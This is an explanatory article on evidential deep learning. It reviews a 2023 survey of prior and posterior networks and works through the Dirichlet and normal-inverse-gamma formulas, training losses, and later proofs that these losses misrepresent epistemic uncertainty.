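# Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen's survey of evidential deep learning

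## The survey and the ideas it builds on

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image or a patient record, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Those probabilities are often a poor guide to how far a user should trust the answer, and researchers in uncertainty quantification look for better ones. Their established methods run several networks, or several variants of one network, and compare the predictions. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2023) reviews an alternative called evidential deep learning, in which a single network predicts, in one pass, a probability distribution over the possible sets of class probabilities (a second-order distribution). If the method works as intended, an unfamiliar input produces a flat distribution, a sign that the network has no basis for an answer.

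Dennis Ulmer posted a first version of the survey as a preprint in October 2021, under a different title and as its only author. Christian Hardmeier and Jes Frellsen co-wrote the final version, which the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published on 4 April 2023. They also supervised Ulmer's doctoral thesis, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), which was submitted in Copenhagen and condenses the survey in its background chapter. The three say they wrote the survey because they were dissatisfied with the established methods, which either require extra computation or produce predictions too alike to be informative. They also rewrote the main derivations of the evidential literature in one notation, first for classification and then for regression.

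### What one set of probabilities leaves out

A standard classifier ends in a softmax function, which exponentiates the network's K raw scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the class probabilities π₁, …, π_K are positive and add up to one. Suppose that K = 3 and the output is one third for each class. The uncertainty is aleatoric if the input lies where the three classes overlap, in which case one third each may be exactly right and more data would change nothing. It is epistemic if the network saw nothing like the input during training, so that its training gives no basis for favoring any class. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge and should shrink as training data grow. The softmax output is the same in both cases. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) counts the epistemic uncertainty of such a predictor as zero, because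 the predictor treats its one predicted distribution as exactly known.

Classifiers often do not produce a uniform output for unfamiliar inputs. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) explained this mathematically for classifiers with ReLU activations (units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero). Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its raw scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. If one feature of an input increases without limit, the input eventually enters an unbounded region and stays there. If every raw score depends on that feature in this region, the scores go to plus or minus infinity, the softmax saturates, and the probabilities stop changing. One class's probability approaches 1 unless two of the scores change at the same rate. A single network can therefore be most confident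 on the inputs furthest from its training data.

Ulmer and Cinà extended the argument to ensembles and to four common uncertainty scores, showing that each score approaches a constant far from the data. This part of the result is weaker because it shows only that the scores stop changing with distance, and the constant need not be low. In their plots of a two-dimensional toy data set, a single network and an ordinary ensemble had wide areas of constant uncertainty, while an ensemble trained to keep its members diverse showed this much less. The survey cites the proof and a 2021 objection by Pearce and colleagues, who argued that low-dimensional plots are partly misleading and that unfamiliar inputs in high dimensions tend to fall in regions of higher uncertainty. Ulmer and Cinà ended by listing ways forward, including the kind of network the survey reviews, which predicts a Dirichlet distribution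 instead of a single set of probabilities.

### Averaging over many networks

The textbook remedy is Bayesian model averaging. Write θ for the weights of a network, x for an input, y for its label and D for the training data. Many settings of θ are compatible with D, and the average runs over all of them:

P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The factor p(θ | D), the posterior over the weights, is large for settings that fit the data well. Where the data say little, well-fitting networks can still contradict one another, and their disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. The usual way to measure it subtracts one entropy from another. With H for Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, and E for the average over the posterior,

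I[y, θ | x, D] = H[ E P(y | x, θ) ] − E[ H[ P(y | x, θ) ] ]

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction and represents total uncertainty. The second is the average entropy of the individual predictions and represents aleatoric uncertainty. Their difference, the mutual information, is how much one would expect to learn about the weights from seeing the true label. It is zero when all the networks agree.

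Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size. There are too many weights, they interact through non-linear functions, and even the normalising constant of p(θ | D) requires an integral over every possible setting of them. Researchers instead average over M sampled settings. The error falls in proportion to 1/√M, so halving it takes four times as many samples, and this rate holds only if the samples come from the true posterior. Deep ensembles, the most trusted approximation, train M networks separately. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) write in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the computation required usually keeps M between five and ten, and that a sample this small systematically misses less probable predictions, which distorts the epistemic estimate in particular. Monte Carlo dropout needs less computation because it trains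 only one network, then runs it repeatedly with random units switched off. But Ulmer notes that it tends to explore only a limited part of the posterior, and it still needs many passes for each input.

### From many networks to one

The survey's framework comes from Malinin and Gales, who in 2018 put one more level into the average. In their version a network with weights θ does not output a single set of class probabilities π. It outputs a density p(π | x, θ) over all such sets, and the prediction becomes a double integral:

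P(y | x, D) = ∬ P(y | π) p(π | x, θ) p(θ | D) dπ dθ

Each factor represents a different kind of uncertainty. P(y | π) represents aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains in the label once the class probabilities are known. The density p(π | x, θ) represents the uncertainty in the class probabilities that one network predicts for one input. Malinin and Gales call this distributional uncertainty and attribute it to a mismatch between the input and the training data. The posterior p(θ | D) represents epistemic uncertainty, as before.

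So far the formula is harder to compute than the one it replaces. The saving comes from training one network, taking its final weights θ̂, and treating the posterior as if all its mass sat on that single point. In symbols, p(θ | D) ≈ δ(θ − θ̂), where δ is the Dirac delta function. The integral over the weights then disappears:

P(y | x, D) ≈ ∫ P(y | π) p(π | x, θ̂) dπ

With a suitable density for π, the remaining integral can be solved exactly. Replacing the distribution over weights with a single set of weights is a convenience, however, and one training run provides no evidence that other weights that fit the data well would have given the same answer.

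Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of removing the factor that carried epistemic uncertainty. Evidential methods can no longer read this uncertainty from the weights, so they read it from the spread of the predicted density, which the network must learn to output correctly. They also lose the variety of solutions in an ensemble, which might have helped on new data. A few methods, including those of Haussmann and colleagues (2019) and Zhao and colleagues (2020), keep a distribution over the weights alongside the predicted density.

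A small demonstration in the thesis shows how evidential networks are meant to behave. Ulmer trained three models on the Iris data, a set of flower measurements from three species: an ensemble of 50 networks, a dropout model run 50 times, and one evidential network of the kind Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018. For a flower in the region where two species overlap, the evidential network placed its density between those two, and most of the other models' predictions fell there too. For a point far from all three species, the ensemble and the dropout model still favoured two of them, while the evidential network returned an almost flat density. These are hand-picked points in a very small data set, so they don't show how often this behaviour occurs.

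### The Dirichlet distribution and its update by counting

The suitable density for class probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution. It has one positive number α_k per class, called a concentration parameter, and its density at π is

Dir(π; α) = (1 / B(α)) · π₁^(α₁ − 1) · … · π_K^(α_K − 1)

where B(α) is a constant that makes the total probability one. The sum of the parameters, α₀, is the precision. Averaging over the distribution gives α_k / α₀ as the probability of class k, which is the exact solution of the integral above. If all parameters equal 1, every exponent is zero and the density is flat, so that any set of class probabilities is as likely as any other. As α₀ grows with the ratios held fixed, the density contracts around its mean.

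What recommends the Dirichlet distribution is the way it absorbs data. Suppose that someone starts from parameters α_k and observes N_k examples of each class. The likelihood of those observations is the product of the terms π_k^N_k. Multiplying it by the density above just adds the exponents, so the result is again a Dirichlet distribution, with

new α_k = old α_k + N_k

Someone who starts from the flat distribution (1, 1, 1) and sees 99 examples of each of three classes arrives at (100, 100, 100). The predicted probability of each class is one third both before and after, but the later prediction is based on 297 observations.

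A network needs few changes to output such a distribution. Its designers replace the softmax with another function that keeps the outputs positive, such as an exponential, and treat the K outputs either as the distribution's parameters or as amounts to add to a fixed starting value, usually 1. Sensoy and colleagues took the second interpretation from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, which gave the field its name and lets a belief include an explicit share of "don't know". The added amounts are called evidence or pseudo-counts, but the network outputs them without counting any observations for the given input. The update rule guarantees that certainty follows observation only when the counts are real, so the guarantee doesn't apply to these outputs.

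### Reading uncertainty from the parameters

The Dirichlet distribution has closed formulas for the quantities that Bayesian model averaging must estimate by sampling. They use the digamma function ψ, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The expected entropy, which measures aleatoric uncertainty, is

E[H] = −Σ (α_k / α₀) · (ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1))

and the mutual information between the label and the class probabilities is the total entropy minus that amount:

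I[y, π] = −Σ (α_k / α₀) · (log(α_k / α₀) − ψ(α_k + 1) + ψ(α₀ + 1))

A third measure, vacuity, is K / α₀. It equals 1 when a network has added no evidence to the flat distribution and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates.

The two Dirichlet distributions from the counting example have the same total entropy, log 3 = 1.099 in natural logarithms, but different expected entropies. With parameters (1, 1, 1), the expected entropy is ψ(4) − ψ(2) = 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833, since differences of ψ at whole numbers reduce to sums of fractions. With (100, 100, 100), it is 1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/300 = 1.095.

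| Parameters | Predicted probabilities | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 | 1 |
| (100, 100, 100) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | 1.095 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

A softmax classifier would report only the second and third columns, where the rows are identical. But the mutual information differs by a factor of about 80, and the vacuity by a factor of 100. The first row describes an input about which nothing is known, and the second describes one that is almost certainly ambiguous.

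Authors disagree about what to call the mutual information. Ulmer and colleagues follow Malinin and Gales and call it distributional uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty they point to summaries of the parameters: the largest α_k, the precision α₀, or vacuity. In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) and the article by Wimmer and colleagues, mutual information is the measure of epistemic uncertainty. The survey's distinction is clear in the double integral, where the two kinds of uncertainty belong to different factors. It is harder to maintain once a single network has replaced the posterior, because every measure is then a function of the same K numbers. Among predictions with the same probabilities, mutual information and vacuity both fall as α₀ rises, so they give the same ranking. The survey separates the two kinds by the shape of the density, which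 is a difference of degree. A density that is spread out but still leans towards one corner signals epistemic uncertainty, and a completely flat one signals distributional uncertainty.

The survey also repeats a warning that the split may be inaccurate precisely when epistemic uncertainty is high, because when a model has learned little, its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is uncertain too. In the first row of the table, complete ignorance about π implies only that the true entropy of the label lies between 0 and 1.099, yet the formula gives 0.833 as the aleatoric uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues develop this objection and show that the expected entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. They also object to the total, since it depends only on the mean and is the same for the ignorant and the well-informed prediction.

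They found that a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which concentrates its density near the three corners, has higher mutual information than the flat distribution, the standard representation of ignorance (0.844 against 0.265). A network that outputs its parameters through an exponential can produce values below 1, but one that adds non-negative evidence to a flat prior cannot. By 2024 Ulmer was describing the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as blurred and citing proposals to treat sources of uncertainty as a spectrum.

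All of these measures depend on the network producing a Dirichlet distribution of the right shape, which ordinary training does not ensure. The usual objective penalises wrong answers on the training inputs but does not constrain the spread of the density on other inputs.

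## How the surveyed networks are built and trained

The usual training loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. For a network that outputs a Dirichlet distribution, that probability is α_y / α₀, where y is the correct class. Multiplying every parameter by ten doesn't change this ratio, so if class 1 is correct, the parameters (4, 1, 1) and (40, 10, 10) both have a loss of 0.405, although the second set has ten times the precision. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, therefore described the precision as degenerate under cross-entropy training. Ordinary training also doesn't encourage a network to output a flat distribution for an unfamiliar input, so each method Ulmer and colleagues review has to encourage this in some other way.

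The survey classifies the methods by task (classification or regression) and by what the network's outputs represent. Prior networks output the parameters of a prior distribution, while posterior networks output those of a posterior, typically by adding evidence to a fixed prior of (1, …, 1). This imitates the Bayesian update that adds observed class counts to the prior. The survey also records whether training requires out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Among the classification methods, six of the ten prior networks and five of the nine posterior networks need none. Three of the posterior networks generate artificial OOD examples because real ones are hard to obtain. Four of the five regression methods predict a prior.

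### Prior networks

Malinin and Gales fix the precision by specifying a complete target distribution for every training input. Their loss measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ p log(p / q), which is zero when p and q are identical and generally changes if they swap places. With α̂ for the target parameters, the loss is

E_in KL( Dir(α̂) ‖ Dir(α) ) + E_out KL( Dir(1, …, 1) ‖ Dir(α) )

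The first average runs over the training data and the second over OOD inputs, such as random noise or images from another data set. The target for OOD inputs is flat. For the training data, the designer must choose a target precision α̂₀ and a small probability ε for each wrong class. Without ε, the target would be infinitely sharp and difficult to learn. With α̂₀ = 100 and ε = 0.01, the target for class 1 out of three is (98, 1, 1). The network's certainty about familiar inputs therefore reflects the α̂₀ chosen before training, which the loss does not tie to the amount of data.

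The order of the two distributions inside the divergence matters when classes overlap. Suppose three classes are equally likely for some input, and the targets for the three possible labels are (101, 1, 1), (1, 101, 1) and (1, 1, 101). Minimising the 2018 loss amounts to fitting one Dirichlet distribution to a mixture of these targets, which has a peak in each corner of the probability simplex. The best fit has parameters of about 0.22 each, so its density is also concentrated in the corners. It should instead have a sharp peak in the centre, because the input is ambiguous.

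Malinin and Gales addressed this in a 2019 follow-up by swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence. Ulmer and colleagues show in their appendix that this reverse form averages the parameters of the targets instead of their densities. In the example, the network then learns (34.3, 34.3, 34.3), which has a single peak in the centre. (The survey's table of losses prints the reverse form for both papers, but the 2018 paper uses the forward one.) Nandy and colleagues (2020) argued that even the reverse loss could leave epistemic and distributional uncertainty hard to tell apart. They trained their network to push the density for OOD inputs to the edges of the space of class probabilities, so that a density that was only spread out could represent epistemic uncertainty.

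All three versions depend on the OOD training data. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) objected in *Posterior Network* that such data are by definition unlikely to be available, and that no explicit set can represent everything outside the training distribution. On an input that resembles neither the in-distribution nor the OOD training data, the parameters can take any positive value, so the network may be arbitrarily certain.

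### Learning the spread from an ensemble

A prior network can also learn from other networks. In ensemble distribution distillation, which Malinin and colleagues introduced in 2020, the designer first trains M ordinary classifiers. Each training input then comes with M sets of class probabilities, π⁽¹⁾ to π⁽ᴹ⁾, and the new network learns the Dirichlet distribution that makes them most likely. It does so by minimising

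−(1/M) Σ log Dir(π⁽ᵐ⁾; α)

The best-fitting distribution is sharp if the classifiers agree and wide if they contradict one another. The target spread therefore comes from disagreement between real models rather than a hand-picked number, and the method needs no OOD data or regulariser. *Regression Prior Networks* (Malinin et al., 2020) reports that distillation also preserves the ensemble's predictive performance, whereas other prior networks perform like a single model, which is typically worse.

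The designer still has to train the whole ensemble, although each later prediction takes only one pass. Fathullah and Gales (2022) reduced the training required by letting teacher and student share most of one network and using random dropout to produce the varied predictions. In both versions, training teaches the student to match the teachers' disagreement only on the inputs used for distillation, so the loss does not guarantee that the student will reproduce that disagreement on unfamiliar inputs.

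### Evidence and the squared loss

The posterior branch begins with Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. Their network outputs evidence e_k through a ReLU or a similar function, and α_k = e_k + 1. For the loss they considered three candidates. One is the ordinary cross-entropy of the mean prediction. Another is the expected cross-entropy over the whole Dirichlet distribution,

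ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y)

which later work calls the uncertainty-aware cross-entropy. The survey prints this formula with its sign reversed, and minimising the printed version would remove evidence from the correct class. Sensoy and colleagues chose the third candidate, an expected squared error, because in their experiments the other two produced excessive evidence and less stable results. With y_k equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, it is

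Σ (y_k − α_k / α₀)² + Σ α_k (α₀ − α_k) / (α₀² (α₀ + 1))

The first sum is the squared error of the mean prediction, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. For the two sets of parameters from the start of the section, with class 1 correct, the values are as follows.

| Parameters | Predicted probabilities | Squared error | Variance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 1) | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.167 | 0.071 | 0.238 |
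| (40, 10, 10) | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.167 | 0.008 | 0.175 |

The predictions are equally good, but the loss rewards higher precision here.

Sensoy and colleagues added a regulariser to discourage misleading evidence. For example, a network trained on handwritten digits may learn that a large loop is evidence for a zero. If few sixes in the training set have such a loop, withdrawing that evidence may raise the total loss. The regulariser is the KL divergence from the uniform Dirichlet distribution, computed after resetting the parameter of the correct class to 1 so that only evidence for wrong classes counts. For (4, 1, 1) it is zero. For (40, 10, 10) it is the divergence of (1, 10, 10) from (1, 1, 1), about 2.20, which at full weight far exceeds the 0.063 by which the extra precision lowered the loss. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, because a strong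 penalty from the start could trap the network at the uniform distribution before it has learned anything.

The regulariser does not penalise evidence for the correct class, however large. When the first class is correct, the parameters (40, 1, 1) give a regulariser of zero and a squared loss of only 0.0055. The regulariser is applied only to training inputs. It trains the network to avoid producing evidence where its answer would be wrong, in the hope that the network will also avoid producing evidence for unseen inputs.

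### Evidence from a density

Charpentier and colleagues replaced that hope with a constraint on the architecture. Their posterior network first passes the input through an encoder, which compresses it into a short list of numbers z, the internal representation. Each class then has its own normalizing flow, a model that learns a probability density by reshaping a simple distribution through a series of invertible steps. If N_k is the number of training examples of class k, the parameters are

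α_k = 1 + N_k · p(z | k)

A density must integrate to one, so the total evidence for class k over all possible representations is exactly N_k. If the network assigns more evidence to one region, less remains for the others.

Suppose that there are 1,000 training examples of each of three classes. The densities below are made up for illustration.

| Input | Densities | Parameters | Predicted probabilities | Vacuity |
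|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of class 1 | 0.5, 0.001, 0.001 | (501, 2, 2) | 0.992, 0.004, 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Between classes 1 and 2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.001 | (201, 201, 2) | 0.498, 0.498, 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Unlike the training data | 0.00001, 0.000001, 0.000001 | (1.01, 1.001, 1.001) | 0.335, 0.332, 0.332 | 0.996 |

In the last row, the density for class 1 is still ten times that of each other class, so a classifier that only compared densities would give class 1 a probability of 83%. But the densities are so small that multiplying them by 1,000 yields almost no evidence, and the fixed prior of 1 per class outweighs it.

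This fallback depends on the encoder, because the formula applies to the encoder's representations rather than to the inputs themselves. If the encoder gives a strange image the same representation as an ordinary one, both receive the same evidence. Ulmer and colleagues consider this a real danger, since a network trained to separate known classes may discard the features that make the image strange.

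The flows add few parameters to the model. The simple type that Charpentier and colleagues settled on has about 80 per class, against 138 million in one of their encoders. They trained the encoder and flows together, using the uncertainty-aware cross-entropy and a term, weighted at only 10⁻⁵, that favours Dirichlet distributions with high entropy. They also normalised the encoder's outputs, which made training more stable by helping representations fall where the flows had learned some density.

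### Regression

In regression the target is a number, and the Dirichlet distribution no longer fits. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, assume that the target y comes from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance σ². Their network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over both unknowns, the normal-inverse-gamma:

μ ~ N(γ, σ²/ν),  σ² ~ Γ⁻¹(α, β)

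Here α is a single shape parameter and has nothing to do with the concentration parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The prediction is γ, and the two uncertainties are

aleatoric: E[σ²] = β / (α − 1)
epistemic: Var[μ] = β / (ν (α − 1))

One can read ν as the number of imagined observations behind the estimate of the mean. With α = 3 and β = 8, the aleatoric uncertainty is 4 for every ν, while the epistemic uncertainty falls from 2 at ν = 2 to 0.2 at ν = 20.

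Averaging over μ and σ² gives a Student-t distribution for y, with location γ, squared scale β(1 + ν)/(να) and 2α degrees of freedom. The survey mixes up these three quantities, giving γ as the degrees of freedom. The main loss is the negative logarithm of this density at the observed y. Amini and colleagues wanted to add a KL term like that of Sensoy and colleagues, but the divergence from a normal-inverse-gamma distribution with zero evidence is undefined. Replacing zero with a small number made the result very sensitive to that number. They instead added the term |y − γ| · (2ν + α), which penalises evidence in proportion to the error. The method needs no OOD data.

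Ulmer and colleagues report an objection by Oh and Shin (2022), who noticed that the network can reduce the main loss on a badly predicted example either by moving γ towards y or by lowering ν, which increases the predicted uncertainty. For an error of 4 with α = 2 and β = 1, lowering ν from 1 to 0.1 reduces the loss from 5.00 to 3.20 without changing the prediction, and raises the epistemic uncertainty from 1 to 10. It also reduces the gradient that pushes γ towards y from 1.00 to 0.53. The regulariser does not prevent this, because it also becomes smaller when ν falls. Higher uncertainty is the right response if the error is unavoidable, so the objection matters where more training would have improved the prediction.

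Oh and Shin added a separate squared-error term that keeps supplying a gradient to γ, and they limited the term's growth for large errors. Meinert and Lavin (2021) made a similar criticism in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* and removed one of the network's degrees of freedom by tying β and ν together through a fixed constant.

The only posterior method for regression in the survey is the natural posterior network (Charpentier and others, 2022), which also handles classification and counts. It uses a single flow to determine how much evidence to assign to an input, and a second output to estimate the parameter values that the evidence supports. The final parameters are a weighted average of the prior and this second output, so for an input with very low density they again stay close to the prior.

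### One objective under several names

In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), Shen, Ryu and colleagues doubt that the survey's main division is useful. They prove that several of the classification losses are special cases of one objective, and that some are the same loss in different notation (Theorem 4.1).

The core of the argument takes a few lines. Start with the reverse KL loss of a prior network, whose target has 1 + c for the correct class and 1 for every other class. Writing out the divergence and dropping constants gives

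c · E[−log π_y] − H(Dir(α))

where H is the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution. Dividing by c does not change which parameters minimise the loss, and E[−log π_y] equals ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y). The result is therefore the uncertainty-aware cross-entropy with an entropy term of weight λ = 1/c, which is the loss of the posterior network. A third group of methods, which includes the Belief Matching of Joo and colleagues (2020), starts from variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior. Their loss has the KL divergence from the uniform Dirichlet distribution where the posterior network has the negative entropy, and these two quantities differ only by a constant. Charpentier and colleagues had already noted this last equivalence in 2020.

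The translation also makes the settings comparable. The weight of 10⁻⁵ in the posterior network corresponds to c = 100,000, as if each training label were 100,000 observations.

Prior networks trained with OOD data add a term for those data to the theorem's unified objective, and distillation falls outside it. For the squared loss, Shen and colleagues analyse a simplified form of Sensoy and colleagues' method. They apply the regulariser to the whole Dirichlet distribution, whereas the original method exempts the correct class.

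Shen and colleagues propose classifying methods by four other features: the likelihood, the prior, the use of OOD data, and whether the parameters come directly from the network or from a density. Inconsistent labels in the literature support their case. *Regression Prior Networks* counts the 2018 method of Sensoy and colleagues among the prior networks. The survey's table lists it as a posterior network, but the survey's Iris demonstration calls the same kind of model a prior network. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, also classify the 2018 method as a posterior network.

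The division still reflects how some of the networks construct their output. A method that adds evidence to a fixed prior of 1 gives exactly the uniform distribution for an input without evidence, whereas a network that outputs its parameters through an exponential must learn to do this. This difference does not always match the survey's division, because several variational methods on the posterior side also predict their parameters directly. A fixed prior also does not limit how much evidence a network may add. The survey groups the method of Sensoy and colleagues, which leaves the amount unbounded, with that of Charpentier and colleagues, which ties it to the number of training examples.

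## What the proofs show about epistemic uncertainty

The 2023 survey by Ulmer and colleagues reports a mathematical objection to many of the methods it covers. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) had argued that common training losses violate basic requirements for a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Later papers corrected part of the proof, extended the rest to more methods and worked out which distribution several of the losses favour.

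### A missing level of data

A classifier can learn class probabilities from training data that contain only labels. This works because losses such as cross-entropy and squared error are proper scoring rules, which means their expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, predicting a 0.7 probability of heads minimizes the expected value of either loss.

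Evidential deep learning tries to learn a second-order distribution from labels, much as ordinary training learns a first-order one. Bengs and colleagues explain why the analogy fails. Estimating a Dirichlet distribution in the usual statistical way would require a sample of different probability vectors drawn from it. But a coin has one fixed probability of heads, and more tosses only produce more labels. A second-order distribution describes someone's knowledge of the coin, not the coin itself, so there is no true one that minimizing a loss could recover.

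Because there is no true distribution to compare against, Bengs and colleagues set two minimal requirements. First, as the number of examples N grows, the reported uncertainty should never rise on average, and at some point it should fall. Second, as N approaches infinity, the uncertainty should vanish and the whole distribution should concentrate on the true class probabilities.

They tested the losses on coin tosses, which have no input. This setup is less artificial than it looks because a real data set rarely contains the same input twice, so a learner has to assume that nearby inputs have similar class probabilities. A decision tree makes this assumption explicit by treating all inputs in one region as tosses of the same coin.

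### The coin toss

Suppose that 7 of 10 tosses land heads, and write π₁ for the probability of heads. Under the uncertainty-aware cross-entropy without a regulariser, the loss of a second-order distribution is the average of

−0.7 log π₁ − 0.3 log(1 − π₁)

over the values of π₁ that the distribution considers possible. This expression is lowest at π₁ = 0.7, and including any other value raises the average. The best prediction therefore puts all its probability on 0.7. Among Dirichlet distributions, the parameters (7, 3) have a loss of 0.664 and (70, 30) a loss of 0.616, and the loss approaches 0.611 as the precision goes to infinity. The calculation is the same for 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. Total certainty is optimal at any sample size, even after a single toss.

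This is Theorem 1 of Bengs and colleagues. It holds for every loss that is convex in the predicted probabilities, including the squared error that Sensoy and colleagues use.

A regulariser penalises certainty. Bengs and colleagues gave two further theorems for this case. According to Theorem 2, if the regulariser's weight λ is too large, the distribution cannot contract onto the truth. According to Theorem 3, if λ is too small, the best prediction is fully certain at every sample size N, so uncertainty cannot fall with more data.

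Shen and colleagues found the same error in both proofs. Bengs and colleagues had taken the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point to be 0, but its differential entropy is minus infinity. With the correct value, total certainty has infinite loss for any positive λ, so Theorem 3 fails. The conclusion of Theorem 2 holds in a stronger form, since the distribution does not contract onto the truth for any positive λ.

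### A target that does not depend on the data set's size

The stronger form follows from Theorem 5.1 of Shen and colleagues, which gives the exact distribution that minimises the regularised loss. For classification, the derivation is short. Let p_k be the true probability of class k for some input, and let Q be the predicted distribution over class probabilities. The expected loss is

Σ p_k E[−log π_k] + λ KL( Q ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) )

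Dividing by λ and collecting the logarithms gives

E[ log Q(π) − log( π₁^(p₁/λ) · … · π_K^(p_K/λ) ) ] + constant

Up to a normalising factor, the product inside the second logarithm is the density of a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + p_k/λ. The whole expression is thus the KL divergence between Q and that distribution, plus a constant, and it is lowest when the two are equal:

α_k = 1 + p_k/λ,  α₀ = K + 1/λ

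This has the form of the counting update, with p_k/λ in place of the observed count N_k, but it does not depend on the number of training examples. With K = 10 and λ = 0.01, the precision is 110 for every input that resembles the training data. If such an input belongs to one class with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.1, its target is (91, 11, 1, …, 1), whether the network has trained on a thousand examples or a billion.

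The table compares this target with real counting for a coin, using λ = 0.1 and a flat prior. Mutual information is the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

| Tosses | Heads | Counting update | Mutual information | Minimum of the regularised loss | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 0.137 | (11, 1) | 0.035 |
| 10 | 5 | (6, 6) | 0.040 | (6, 6) | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 500 | (501, 501) | 0.0005 | (6, 6) | 0.040 |

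The two methods agree at ten tosses because 1/λ happens to be 10. The minimum of the loss has the precision of ten observations whether the coin is tossed once or a thousand times. Its mutual information even rises slightly between the first row and the last. This example therefore violates the requirement that uncertainty fall with N, even though the proof of Theorem 3 does not hold.

Bengs and colleagues trace the problem to where the prior enters. Ordinary Bayesian learning uses one prior for the whole data set, and a large enough data set outweighs it. Evidential losses add the regulariser once for each training example, so regularisation grows in proportion to the data, and the balance between the two, set by λ, does not change.

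Changing λ also changes the reported aleatoric uncertainty, which should be a fixed property of the data. For a fair coin, the correct entropy is 0.693, but the target's expected entropy is 0.553 at λ = 1, 0.653 at λ = 0.1 and 0.688 at λ = 0.01.

Theorem 5.1 applies to the reverse-KL prior networks, Belief Matching and the posterior network's loss. A more general version covers regression methods with a similar loss, including the natural posterior network. The simplified form of Sensoy and colleagues' loss also has a fixed target, but no closed formula exists for it. Their original regulariser exempts evidence for the correct class, so if an input can have only one label, the loss keeps falling as evidence for that label grows, and total certainty is again optimal.

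### Could another loss work?

In 2022 Bengs and colleagues left open whether another loss might provide the right incentive. They took up the question in 2023 by studying scoring rules for second-order distributions. Shen and colleagues summarise that study as assuming that a true second-order distribution exists and concluding that there is virtually no proper scoring rule for learning it from labels.

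A loss computed from a single label cannot distinguish two distributions over class probabilities that have the same mean. Suppose class probabilities π are drawn from the true distribution and a label is then drawn from π. Class k appears with probability equal to the mean of π_k, so the expected loss depends on the true distribution only through its mean. For example, Dirichlet distributions with parameters (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both produce each label a third of the time. Two labels from the same draw of π would help distinguish them, because the labels agree half the time in the first case and about a third of the time in the second, but training sets seldom provide such pairs.

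Shen and colleagues think the result has limited reach because evidential methods minimise a different kind of objective, a KL divergence to a target distribution. This is convincing for distillation, where an ensemble supplies several probability vectors for each input and so provides the missing level of data. It is less convincing for the other methods because their target is a function of one label, so their expected loss still depends only on how often each label occurs.

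### A reference for comparison

The two requirements specify how uncertainty should change as data accumulate, but not how large it should be at a given N. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard for this, called the reference distribution. It is the distribution of predictions an ordinary classifier would make for the same input if it were trained many times, each time on a newly collected training set of size N. The distribution is wide if the prediction depends heavily on which examples are in the training set. Ideally, an evidential network should output this distribution after training on just one of the sets.

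For a fair coin, the reference distribution has a standard deviation of 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000. The regularised loss with λ = 0.01 gives Beta parameters of (51, 51) in the limit, with a standard deviation of 0.049. A fixed λ can therefore come close to the reference at 100 tosses but be wrong by a factor of ten at 10,000.

Jürgens and colleagues do not present the reference as the true epistemic uncertainty. It varies with the network architecture, the loss and the optimiser, and computing it requires access to the process that generates the data, so the comparison is limited to simulations. A Bayesian could also reject the reference because it describes how predictions vary across hypothetical data sets rather than what one data set supports.

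They divide the evidential losses by whether the loss averages over the second-order distribution before or after scoring. An inner loss averages the class probabilities first and scores the result. An outer loss scores every possible set of class probabilities and averages the scores. Of the 16 methods they list, ten use an outer loss, mostly for classification, and six use an inner loss, mostly for regression.

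Theorem 3.3 shows that, without a regulariser, total certainty on the training inputs minimises an outer loss. This extends the coin-toss result to networks that take inputs and to regression and counts. An unregularised inner loss depends only on the averaged prediction. Theorem 3.2 shows that for Dirichlet and normal-inverse-gamma distributions, many parameter settings produce the same average and therefore the same loss, just as (4, 1, 1) and (40, 10, 10) give the same ordinary cross-entropy.

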